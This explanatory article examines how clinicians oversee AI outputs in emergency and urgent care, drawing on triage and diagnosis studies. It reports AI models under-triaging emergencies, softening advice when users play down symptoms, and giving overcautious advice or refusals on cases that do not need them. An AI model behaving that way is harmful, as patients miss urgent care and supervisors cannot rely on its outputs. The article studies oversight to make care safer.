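# Human oversight of AI outputs in urgent medical care

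## What is human oversight of a clinical AI output, and when is it dependable?

Human oversight, or supervision, of a clinical AI output means that a named person can see the output, judge it, and change or stop it before it harms a patient. This person, the supervising clinician, is a licensed professional who reviews the output and is responsible for the decision. Many outputs now come from large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce text, such as a list of possible diagnoses or a reply to a patient. Others come from multimodal models, which also take in images or other signals. Clinical decision support is an older term for any software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient.

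People who recommend AI tools for emergency care usually do so on the condition that a human reviews the output. Ashiq, Munir and Yousaf (2026), in *Clinical Applications, Opportunities, and Implementation Challenges of AI in Emergency Medicine*, write that LLMs should not act as autonomous decision-makers there and that safe use requires human review. It is harder to define what the reviewer must be able to do, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, complain that proposals for oversight typically leave this unspecified. A doctor who signs a drafted note without reading it still formally meets the condition.

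### Why urgent care is a hard place to supervise

Emergency departments take anyone who arrives, from patients with a sprained ankle to those in cardiac arrest. Urgent care clinics and same-day appointments see milder problems on average, but a few of their patients are dangerously ill, and the clinician has one short visit to identify them. Over the telephone, a nurse or call handler decides without seeing the patient whether the caller needs an ambulance, an appointment or advice. All of these settings do some form of triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care.

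Emergency clinicians have little time and little information for checking an AI output. Staff often have four hours between a patient's arrival and the decision to admit or discharge, as Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Triage to Discharge*, a survey of language-processing research for emergency departments, and a physician divides that time among several patients. Patients arrive early in an illness with vague symptoms and few prior records, as Ashiq and colleagues point out, and some are intoxicated, confused or unable to speak the staff's language. So the supervising clinician often has no confirmed answer to check an output against, and early in the visit a wrong suggestion may fit the available facts as well as a right one.

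Emergency physicians are also interrupted 5 to 15 times an hour, according to *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* gives averages of 9.7 interruptions an hour for emergency physicians and 3.9 for primary-care physicians. The evidence does not establish that interrupted doctors let more errors through. In *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues (2026) found 19 eligible studies, only one of which examined task errors directly, and they claim no causal link to patient harm. It is safer to say that interruptions break up the time doctors spend reviewing. A doctor who leaves a half-read AI draft to look at another patient's heart tracing has to find the place again afterward.

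That heart tracing also shows how quickly an error can cause harm. Guidelines call for a physician to read the tracing of a patient with chest pain within 10 minutes of arrival, because delay in recognising a major heart attack raises the risk of death and lasting damage. Even a careful review of a wrong reading is too late to prevent that delay if it happens 40 minutes after arrival.

### What the models produce, and who sees it first

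When a patient arrives at the emergency department, a model can suggest an urgency level based on their complaint and vital signs. Most triage scales have five levels, with level 1 the most urgent. The triage nurse sees the suggestion, normally with the patient still present. Under-triage occurs if the nurse accepts a level that is not urgent enough, and the patient may then spend a long time in the waiting room before anyone reassesses them. Amiot and Potier (2025), two emergency physicians in France, particularly worry in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Emergency Medicine* about an unexplained "low priority" label that prolongs the wait. For a patient having a heart attack, the harm starts within minutes. Over-triage, a rating more urgent than the patient's condition warrants, mostly harms other patients, who wait longer as a result.

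A diagnosis list goes to the physician working up the patient. Its errors tend to cause harm over hours because nobody orders the tests the patient needs, and the dangerous error is often an omission. Any competent reader can strike out an implausible suggestion, but only someone who would have thought of a torn aorta anyway will notice that it is missing from a plausible list of eight conditions. Physicians also get poor feedback, since many emergency patients go home without a definitive diagnosis, and a wrong list may be discovered days later or never.

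A physician has to sign AI-drafted notes and discharge texts. In *The EM Physician's AI Stack*, an article for the American College of Emergency Physicians, He (2026) lists the errors a department should count before adopting such a tool: invented history or examination findings, omitted negatives that matter clinically, and the wrong side, timing, dose or drug. An error in a note usually causes harm hours or days later, when the next clinician relies on it. An error in discharge text takes effect sooner because the patient follows the text at home the same evening. In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) designed a review process for such medication instructions that sends a draft to a human if its dose, timing or route contradicts the medication record or if a safety warning is missing. If a patient leaves with the wrong dose on paper,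 someone has to think to phone them to correct it.

How quickly an error in a drafted image report causes harm depends on the finding. Gaube and colleagues describe a tool that looks for fresh bleeding on a head CT scan, where a radiologist or emergency clinician reviews the tool's flags and makes the decision. A missed bleed can kill within hours. Some tools also set the order in which radiologists read scans. If such a tool rates a scan with a bleed as normal, the scan moves down the queue, which delays the review that might have caught the error.

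Three terms describe how well a tool detects bleeds on head scans. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here the scans that show a bleed. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Calibration is how closely the tool's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of a hundred scans marked "90 percent likely", about ninety should show a bleed. Calibration matters for oversight because a hurried reader will look hardest at the outputs with low stated confidence. Ashiq and colleagues warn that a confident but unreliable prediction can give false reassurance, and the reader then gives too little scrutiny to an output that needs it.

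The patient interview differs from all of these uses because the patient sees the output first. A chatbot asks about symptoms before the visit, and the patient may act on any reassurance immediately. Someone with chest pain who reads that it sounds muscular may close the app. Under live supervision, a clinician watches the conversation and can interrupt. Under asynchronous supervision, a clinician reviews the AI's work afterwards, before any advice reaches the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes an asynchronous design in which the system only takes the history, and a clinician must review the case before the patient receives a diagnosis or a plan. This removes much of the immediate danger, but if the chatbot failed to ask a question, the summary the clinician reads may not show the omission.

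### What makes a supervisor more than a bystander

The fullest philosophical answer comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a group drawn from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

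- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and the action that would avert it;
- self-control, the ability to decide on that action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, which in this role means wanting to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues also use causal power, epistemic access and self-control together as their test of moral responsibility. By this test, a clinician who had no real chance to see an error is not morally responsible for missing it, whatever the local policy on sign-off. They caution that legal responsibility is separate and varies between legal systems. They treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given setting needs.

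In a hospital, epistemic access means that the clinician can see the evidence behind the output, such as the scan, the vital signs, or the interview transcript. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review from another specialty, adds that the clinician must understand how the system tends to fail. Access varies a good deal between uses. A doctor checking a drafted note can compare it with their memory of the visit, but a doctor reading the summary of a pre-visit interview was not there and has to open the transcript or ask the patient again.

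Sterz and colleagues do not count competence among the four conditions because they think it affects oversight through them. For example, a physician with long experience of a disease is more likely to know when a system has diagnosed it wrongly. But hospitals most want AI tools where the person checking the output is least equipped to find an error. Ashiq and colleagues see a particular appeal in using the tools to support junior clinicians, and in imaging where no specialist is immediately available.

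Time pressure limits both a reviewer's knowledge and their power to act. A reviewer with only a few seconds cannot examine the evidence and may not have time to override the output. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, sets a demanding standard in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), with a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while a person is overseeing. The EDPS did not write it for hospitals, and emergency physicians do not work under those conditions. Selective review can save time by sending only some outputs, chosen by risk or uncertainty, to a clinician for individual review, but errors in that selection are an added risk.

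A policy document can easily grant clinicians the authority to overrule an AI output, but whether they use it depends on the consequences they face for doing so. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) lists real authority among the things that organisations wrongly take for granted, since operators may hold back for fear that the system will later prove right. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag means a biopsy the patient probably does not need. Rejecting it means extra documentation, a conversation to reassure the patient, and liability for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. The software allows the specialist to override the flag, but these consequences discourage it. Gaube and colleagues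 use the term "illusion of control" for situations where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

The last requirement is that the output has not already shaped the reviewer's judgment. Someone who sees an answer first tends to notice the facts that agree with it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Automation bias is the broader tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and experiments are needed to establish how strongly it affects clinicians. Sterz and colleagues observe that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational to turn one's attention to other tasks, and that people become careless after months without a bad consequence. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the resulting loss of alertness vigilance decrement. A more accurate model can therefore have a less watchful supervisor, and its rare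 errors may be more likely to be missed.

The standard remedy for anchoring is to have clinicians form their own view before they see the output. Sterz and colleagues report that this partly works, but that people accept the system less. It also takes time, often the same time the tool was supposed to save. It makes little sense for drafted notes, since a doctor who has already written the note doesn't need a draft.

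Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, regard human vigilance as an unreliable safeguard and call for designs that support it. Toro-Tobon objects to making already stretched clinicians ultimately responsible for a system's safety. Sterz and colleagues consider the general research on automation mixed, with documented cases of operators catching the machine's mistakes. On both views, how well oversight works depends on working conditions, and neither gives a hospital grounds to assume that its own reviewers are catching errors. The EDPS adds that a system that needs frequent human correction to avoid harm is not ready for use, however good the supervisor.

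### Oversight as a chain

Gaube and colleagues model oversight as a loop in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, and intervenes. In what they call real-time oversight, which concerns a single output for a single patient, the clinician has to open the output, notice the error, and correct it before it takes effect. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that clinicians correct in time.

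The figures below are illustrative and come from no study. Each share applies only to the errors that got past the step before.

| Step | Share that succeed | Left of 100 wrong outputs | A typical way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician opens the output | 0.90 | 90 | Signs the draft unread |
| Clinician notices the error | 0.80 | 72 | The text is fluent and fits the first impression |
| Clinician changes the output | 0.95 | 68 | Doubts own judgment, or the override takes too long |
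| Change comes in time | 0.90 | 62 | The patient has already gone home |

The catch rate is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 62 percent, so 38 of every 100 wrong outputs still reach the patient even though each step succeeds at least 80 percent of the time. If training enabled clinicians to notice every error in the outputs they opened, the catch rate would rise only to 77 percent, because some drafts would still go unread and some corrections would still come too late. A crowded shift weakens all the steps together. With shares of 0.80, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.75, the catch rate falls to 32 percent, roughly half its earlier level, at the time when the department relies on the tool most.

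Reviewers also introduce errors when they wrongly change or reject a correct output, which is called a false override. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong. If the reviewer catches 62 percent of the wrong outputs, 19 get through. If the reviewer also makes false overrides on 2 percent of the 950 correct outputs, that adds another 19 errors. Review therefore reduces the total from 50 errors to 38, or by only 24 percent. Whether this makes patients safer depends on how harmful the new errors are compared with the ones the reviewer caught.

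A hospital cannot get these shares from the model's test results or from silent mode, in which the system runs on real cases but its outputs are hidden from staff and do not affect care. Silent mode can show how often the model is wrong on local patients, but not how often reviewers catch its errors, because nobody is reviewing the outputs. The EDPS checklist includes a more direct method, which is to insert simulated errors into the reviewer's work, where this can be done without affecting anyone, and record how many the reviewer finds and how quickly.

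## Why is a model's accuracy not enough to judge it by?

Tests of medical models usually report accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right. By that measure, some models now do better than doctors, and the strongest evidence from an emergency department comes from Boston. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared OpenAI's model o1 with two attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished their training) on 76 real emergency cases. At triage, o1 named the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with 55.3 and 50.0 percent for the physicians.

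### The Boston emergency study

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the method in more detail. The researchers picked patients at random from two weeks of emergency arrivals at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, all of whom went on to a general medical ward or intensive care. They took each patient's record at three points. The triage record held the nurse's note, the main complaint, the vital signs and little else. The second held the emergency doctor's history and examination, with blood results and imaging reports, and the third held the admitting team's notes.

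The two physicians and o1 each listed up to five possible diagnoses from each record. Two other physicians determined each patient's true diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits, and graded the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess who had, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84 percent of the lists and the other for 94 percent. The table shows the share of lists that scored 4 or 5, meaning they contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

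| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to the ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 gave a good list of possible diagnoses for 51 of the 76 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages. At admission, o1 was only two patients ahead of the better physician.

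So the model's advantage was largest when the least information was available, which is also when an emergency department most needs help. But the comparison was limited. Both physicians were internists, and You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* objects to headlines claiming the model beat emergency doctors, since the study tested none. The physicians worked from text alone and could not see how distressed a patient looked. Every patient in the sample was sick enough to admit, so the results don't show how often o1 would suggest a dangerous disease in someone who could safely go home. The later records also contained the treating doctors' reasoning, which may account for some of the improvement from stage to stage.

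These results all come from one hospital and a model released in December 2024, which newer models have since replaced. Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do as well or better. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept because decisions in the department are often about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. They conclude that medicine urgently needs prospective trials, which would follow patients forward through their care.

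### What accuracy is good for

A model must be right most of the time before it is worth supervising, since a doctor who has to correct half its outputs would do better to start from scratch. Accuracy is also easy to measure. Once a team has a set of cases with agreed answers, it can test each new model on them in days.

Accuracy also makes models easy to compare. Brodeur and colleagues found that, on the same 70 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 88.6 percent of lists from o1-preview, an early release of o1, included an exact or very close diagnosis, compared with 72.9 percent of lists from the older GPT-4. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* used physicians' ratings of about 1,500 patients as the standard. Nurses chose the correct triage level 53.1 percent of the time, ChatGPT 4o 76.1 percent and Grok 3 47.0 percent. A hospital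 choosing between those two models for paediatric triage could rule out Grok 3 on this figure alone.

ChatGPT 4o got 24 percent of its ratings wrong, and its accuracy would be the same whether those errors meant rushing children in without need or leaving them in the waiting room.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose 1,000 people arrive at an emergency department, 100 of them have emergencies, and two models each make 50 errors in triaging them. Model A misses 40 of the emergencies and over-triages 10 of the other 900 patients. Model B misses 5 emergencies and over-triages 45 of the other patients.

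| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed, of 100 | 40 | 5 |
| Other patients over-triaged, of 900 | 10 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 95% |
| Specificity | 98.9% | 95% |
| Cost, if a miss counts 20 times an over-triage | 810 | 145 |

If a missed emergency counts as much as 20 over-triages, the weighted error totals are 40 × 20 + 10 = 810 for model A and 5 × 20 + 45 = 145 for model B. The weight of 20 is a judgment, and someone who worries more about crowded waiting rooms might choose a lower one. The totals are equal at a weight of 1, which treats the two errors as equally bad, and model B is better at any higher weight.

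Accuracy also changes with the mix of patients, even when the model stays the same. If half the arrivals were emergencies, model A's accuracy would fall to 79 percent and model B's would stay at 95 percent. On a telephone line where one caller in a hundred has an emergency, model A would score 98.5 percent and look better than model B. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an overall accuracy of 89.11 percent for six models, with the warning that half of the 50 test cases needed immediate emergency evaluation. Sending everybody to the emergency department would have scored 50 percent on those cases, but would score only 10 percent on the 1,000 arrivals above, where calling nobody an emergency would score 90 percent.

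Whether a model errs by rating patients too urgent or not urgent enough also matters to the supervisor. A doctor soon sees an over-triaged patient and can correct the rating, but someone has to go looking for a missed emergency. A nurse rechecking the non-urgent ratings would find one missed emergency in about 23 patients with model A and one in 172 with model B. Model B's few missed emergencies may be easier to overlook, though, because of vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during prolonged monitoring.

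### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health assistant for consumers, in January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, published a test of its triage advice in *Nature Medicine* the following month. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the team wrote 60 scenarios across 21 specialties, and three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to set the right level of urgency for each. The team then ran every scenario under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 interactions. Some conditions changed the patient's race or gender, for example, and others added someone who played down the symptoms.

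ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of the true emergencies. It did well on textbook cases such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but worse where the danger was less obvious. In one asthma scenario, it listed early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), a news brief, also reports that the odds of the advice shifting toward less urgent care were 11.7 times as high when the scenario minimised the symptoms.

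The errors in the other direction were milder. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), the tool sent none of the patients without an emergency to the emergency department, but it told 64 percent of the non-urgent ones to take steps such as booking an appointment when they only needed rest at home. A banner with a crisis line appeared in 4 of 14 scenarios about suicidal thoughts. Mount Sinai reports that such alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when the person described a specific plan.

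An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the Mount Sinai study was misleading because its design did not reflect how people usually talk to ChatGPT about their health. The study's prompts required the tool to answer with one of four letters, ruled out clarifying questions and restricted it to the information in the message. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) tested a version of the spokesperson's objection by giving 17 scenarios to five other models, first under those exam-like rules and then as ordinary patient messages. Accuracy rose from 63.6 to 70.1 percent.

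The answer format alone made a large difference in the asthma case. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when asked to pick a lettered answer, but recommended it in all 25 when asked to answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count rose from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

This is good evidence against taking the published 51.6 percent as the rate at which ChatGPT Health fails its users. It is weaker as a defence of the product, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not obtain in Australia and so did not test. Language models also wrote the study's scenarios and scored the free-text answers, and three in ten answers were still wrong without the exam rules. When the researchers used the original Mount Sinai prompts, removing the rules helped some models and hurt others. The forced choice is also realistic in emergency departments, where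 triage software normally has to produce a level. A model that describes the danger correctly but picks the wrong level would do the same damage there.

*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) put the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a platform for physicians that retrieves medical sources before it answers. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5 percent of the emergencies, compared with 51.6 percent for ChatGPT Health. The two products were almost equally overcautious with patients who could have stayed at home, at 68.0 and 64.8 percent. Minimising symptoms made no measurable difference to OpenEvidence's advice.

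A model's accuracy can depend on the information in the prompt. OpenEvidence under-triaged 25 percent of emergencies when the prompt lacked objective clinical data, and none when it included them. A triage nurse can supply vital signs, but a person typing at home usually can't, so the same model may be safe enough for the nurse and not for the person at home.

OpenEvidence's accuracy on the clear-cut cases was 71.3 percent, but that figure covers only the 449 of 480 prompts for which it gave a triage level. Counting the 31 refusals as errors would lower it to about 67 percent. Jia and colleagues argue for treating refusal as a separate kind of output, which seems right. "I can't tell from this" is useful to a nurse who can take a blood pressure, but much less so to someone alone at night.

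### How bad the errors are, and what is missing

Errors in the same direction can differ in severity. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7 percent of its 150 responses, and Grok 4.1 in 13.3 percent of its 150. In the 50 responses each model gave about high-risk cases, the rates were 8 and 22 percent. The under-triage was severe in 2 of ChatGPT-5.5's responses and 8 of Grok 4.1's. These counts are too small to rank the models reliably, but a hospital would want to know about the ten severe cases before it looked at either model's overall score.

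Some diagnoses are called "cannot-miss" because overlooking them can kill or disable the patient. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview got a perfect score for presenting its clinical reasoning on 78 of 80 responses to a set of teaching cases, while attending physicians did so on 28 of 80. But the share of cannot-miss diagnoses the model listed at triage was not significantly higher than the share listed by attending physicians, doctors in training or GPT-4. A doctor who saw only the first result would probably expect far more protection from the model than the second result supports.

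Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark that measures harm directly. They started from 100 written consultations, based on real ones at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for advice. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. An action rated 7 or more is one the patient needs, so leaving it out is an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or less is an error of commission. Three physicians rated each action, and an error counted as severe only if all three rated the action at the extreme of the scale.

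Following the models' advice directly could have led to severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the model. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as the torn aorta missing from a diagnosis list, and a reviewer can easily overlook these. Wu and colleagues add that people trust a generally accurate system, and that its incomplete answers look just like complete ones. They call accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and want developers to measure how often, how badly and in what way a system fails.

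The percentages don't transfer directly to emergency care, because the cases were mostly low-acuity outpatient problems and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The automated grader often scored an action as missing when the model had implied it without stating it. Doing nothing may also be worse than following imperfect advice, since it carried a potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases, more than any of the models.

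*IatroBench* (2026), another benchmark, gives some support to the finding on omissions. All six models it tested scored higher on average for harm by omission than for harm by commission. However, Anthropic's Opus did the main scoring and was also one of the six models. It had the lowest omission score, so the ranking of the models deserves less confidence than the general pattern.

### Confidence that tells the reviewer where to look

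Accuracy also doesn't measure how well a model's stated confidence helps a hurried reviewer find its errors. For example, a model might be right on 90 of 100 outputs, with a stated confidence of 99 percent on all of them. A reviewer with time to read only 20 would have to pick at random and would see two of the ten errors on average. Another model might also be right on 90, but with a stated confidence of 99 percent on 80 outputs, of which 79 are right, and 55 percent on the other 20, of which 11 are right. A reviewer who read those 20 would see nine of the ten errors.

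The second model is well calibrated, but calibration alone would not be enough. A model that was right 90 percent of the time and stated 90 percent confidence in every output would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help the reviewer choose which outputs to check. The confidence also has to be lower on the outputs that are wrong.

There is little good evidence on how well current models can detect when their own answers are wrong. Wu and colleagues state that models cannot reliably signal uncertainty or the limits of their knowledge. The Mount Sinai test asked for a confidence percentage with each answer, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues object that these percentages change with the wording of the prompt and shouldn't be treated as calibrated probabilities. Models look better at estimating how likely a disease is given a test result, which is a related task but different from detecting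 their own errors. On five primary care cases, Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview matched an expert panel's reference probabilities modestly better overall than GPT-4 did, and that the estimates of 553 clinicians varied much more widely than either model's.

### Rare patients and reworded cases

An average can hide a group of patients for whom the model fails completely. If 5 percent of a department's patients speak a language that the model handles badly, the model could be wrong about every one of them and still be 95 percent accurate. Small tests also miss rare failures. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a model that makes no dangerous errors in 76 test cases could still make them in about 4 percent of all cases (3 divided by 76). That would be eight patients a day in a department that sees 200.

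Epocrates reports that race, gender and access to care had no significant effect in the ChatGPT Health test, but the Mount Sinai researchers still plan to extend their work to children and to languages other than English. Brodeur and colleagues also warn that o1's performance may vary with diagnoses, patient characteristics and locations they did not examine.

Models can also give different answers to cases that are medically the same. For each of the 100 consultations in NOHARM, specialists chose ten changes that should have made no difference to the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. Wu and colleagues found that every model performed worse on the altered versions. An accuracy of 80 percent could therefore mean that a model is always right about four patients in five, or that it is right about any given patient in four out of five write-ups of the case.

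*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example of sensitivity to wording from a study in which members of the public consulted chatbots about made-up medical cases. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The paper points out that this sensitivity makes it hard for users to understand how the model behaves. The same should hold for supervisors, because a doctor can learn to distrust a tool that always overlooks a certain condition but can't learn much from one that overlooks it only sometimes.

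### A model alone and a model in someone's hands

The haemorrhage example comes from a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Bean and colleagues gave each participant up to two of ten scenarios written by doctors. They asked what kind of care the person in the scenario needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Some participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

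Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and the right level of care in 56.3 percent. Participants working with the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the control group at naming the right level of care, and worse at naming relevant conditions.

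The transcripts show where accuracy was lost. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, partly because people left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The chatbots raised an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct. Participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones, and 38.7 percent of the conditions in their final answers were correct.

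Tests without human users would not have predicted this. A model could score above 80 percent on exam questions about the same conditions while the people using it scored below 20 percent on the scenarios. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, a common way to test medical chatbots. The simulated patients did better than the real participants. Their results only weakly predicted the scenarios in which real people would choose the wrong care, and did not predict how well real people would identify the conditions.

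The models in this experiment date from 2024, and the participants were paid volunteers who imagined being ill at home, without the fear that comes with a real illness. Newer models would presumably do better alone, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether that would help the people using them or just widen the gap between the models' performance and their users'.

Doctors using a model are also less accurate than the model alone, though it helps them more often. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on six diagnostic cases in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and physicians without it scored 74 percent. In a larger trial by Wu and colleagues, 101 generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six patients from the NOHARM cases: two with conventional resources only, two with GPT-5.4, and two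 with any tool they liked. Their plans were better when they had AI available, but still worse than those of the leading models alone.

This was partly because some physicians never used the model, and those who did exchanged only 1.8 messages with it on average. They also left out many of its appropriate recommendations. If they had adopted every recommendation it made to them, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the model's. But a doctor who adopts every recommendation is no longer supervising the model, and the estimate comes from low-acuity cases scored with a rubric.

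## Do clinicians catch a model's errors, and what helps them?

Researchers need to know which outputs are wrong to measure how often doctors catch a model's errors, so they usually write the errors themselves and mix them with sound outputs. A group at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan ran such a trial in the summer of 2025 with doctors who had already taken a course on language models and their limits.

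### The Lahore trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports results for 44 physicians who had received 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to assess the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of invented patients). For each vignette, they could open a recommendation from GPT-4o, use conventional reference sources, or rely on their own knowledge.

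The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive GPT-4o's recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Reading the recommendations was optional, and about 70 percent of the physicians in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

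| | Sound advice on all six | Wrong advice on three of six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Right diagnosis named first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences, which come from a statistical model, are slightly larger than the raw differences of 11.6 and 14.4 points. Neither interval is close to zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

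The averages probably understate the effect of wrong recommendations, because both groups had sound advice on three of the six vignettes. If all six were equally hard and the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the three vignettes with errors would be twice the average gap. In those cases, physicians who had wrong advice available would have named the right diagnosis first about 62 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for those with sound advice.

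On this rough estimate, the physicians still got about six in ten of the flawed cases right. That figure doesn't measure how often they caught ChatGPT's errors, because three in ten physicians never consulted it and so caught none.

Random assignment makes it fairly safe to say that the wrong advice caused the lower scores, but the size of the effect in an emergency department is much harder to estimate. Because the physicians worked from vignettes, they lacked some of the usual ways of discovering an error, such as re-examining the patient or getting a later blood result that contradicts the model's advice. On the other hand, nobody interrupted them. Half the recommendations in one group were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate in a working tool. Errors that frequent might have made the physicians suspicious, in which case doctors who see one error in fifty would do worse. The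 researchers also chose the errors, and the ones GPT-4o makes unprompted may be easier or harder to spot.

The Lahore trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, can't provide the missing baseline. Its physicians without GPT-4 had a median score of 74 percent, almost exactly the score of the misled group in Lahore, but the scores aren't comparable because the two trials used different physicians and ran under different conditions.

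The Lahore study also had no group without training, so it shows only that 20 hours of training did not make doctors safe from bad advice. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. Training may well help doctors use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a simulation study that reviews earlier trials, cites work suggesting that language models help doctors more if the doctors have had AI-literacy training.

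### Errors left in drafted messages

Reviewing a draft takes less work than solving a case, as the Lahore physicians had to, because the doctor can send the draft unchanged. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of review with replies to patients' online portal messages. Medical Economics and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* both summarise the simulation, in which 20 primary care physicians worked through 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors.

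At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and all but one "sent" at least one faulty message. On average, they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. The study was small and used only four errors, so a different four might have given a noticeably different figure. Still, the physicians did poorly at the check hospitals rely on when they call a drafting tool safe because a doctor reads everything first.

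The harm from a missed error depends on what the error is. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of tools that draft replies to patients. In one, six radiation oncologists assessed GPT-4's replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients and judged that about 7 percent carried a risk of severe harm or death. Those patients are sicker than most people who write to a primary care doctor, so the rate should not be applied to ordinary messages.

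In real clinics, doctors and nurses reject most of the drafts. Hu and colleagues list three health systems where staff used between 12 and 20 percent of them. In one of the three, only 2.6 percent of drafts went out with little or no editing. Unused drafts can't hurt patients, so the low uptake protects patients in a way the simulation could not show. But it also suggests that the drafts weren't very useful yet. As drafts improve, staff will presumably use more of them and edit less, and the remaining errors will then reach readers like those Biro and colleagues tested.

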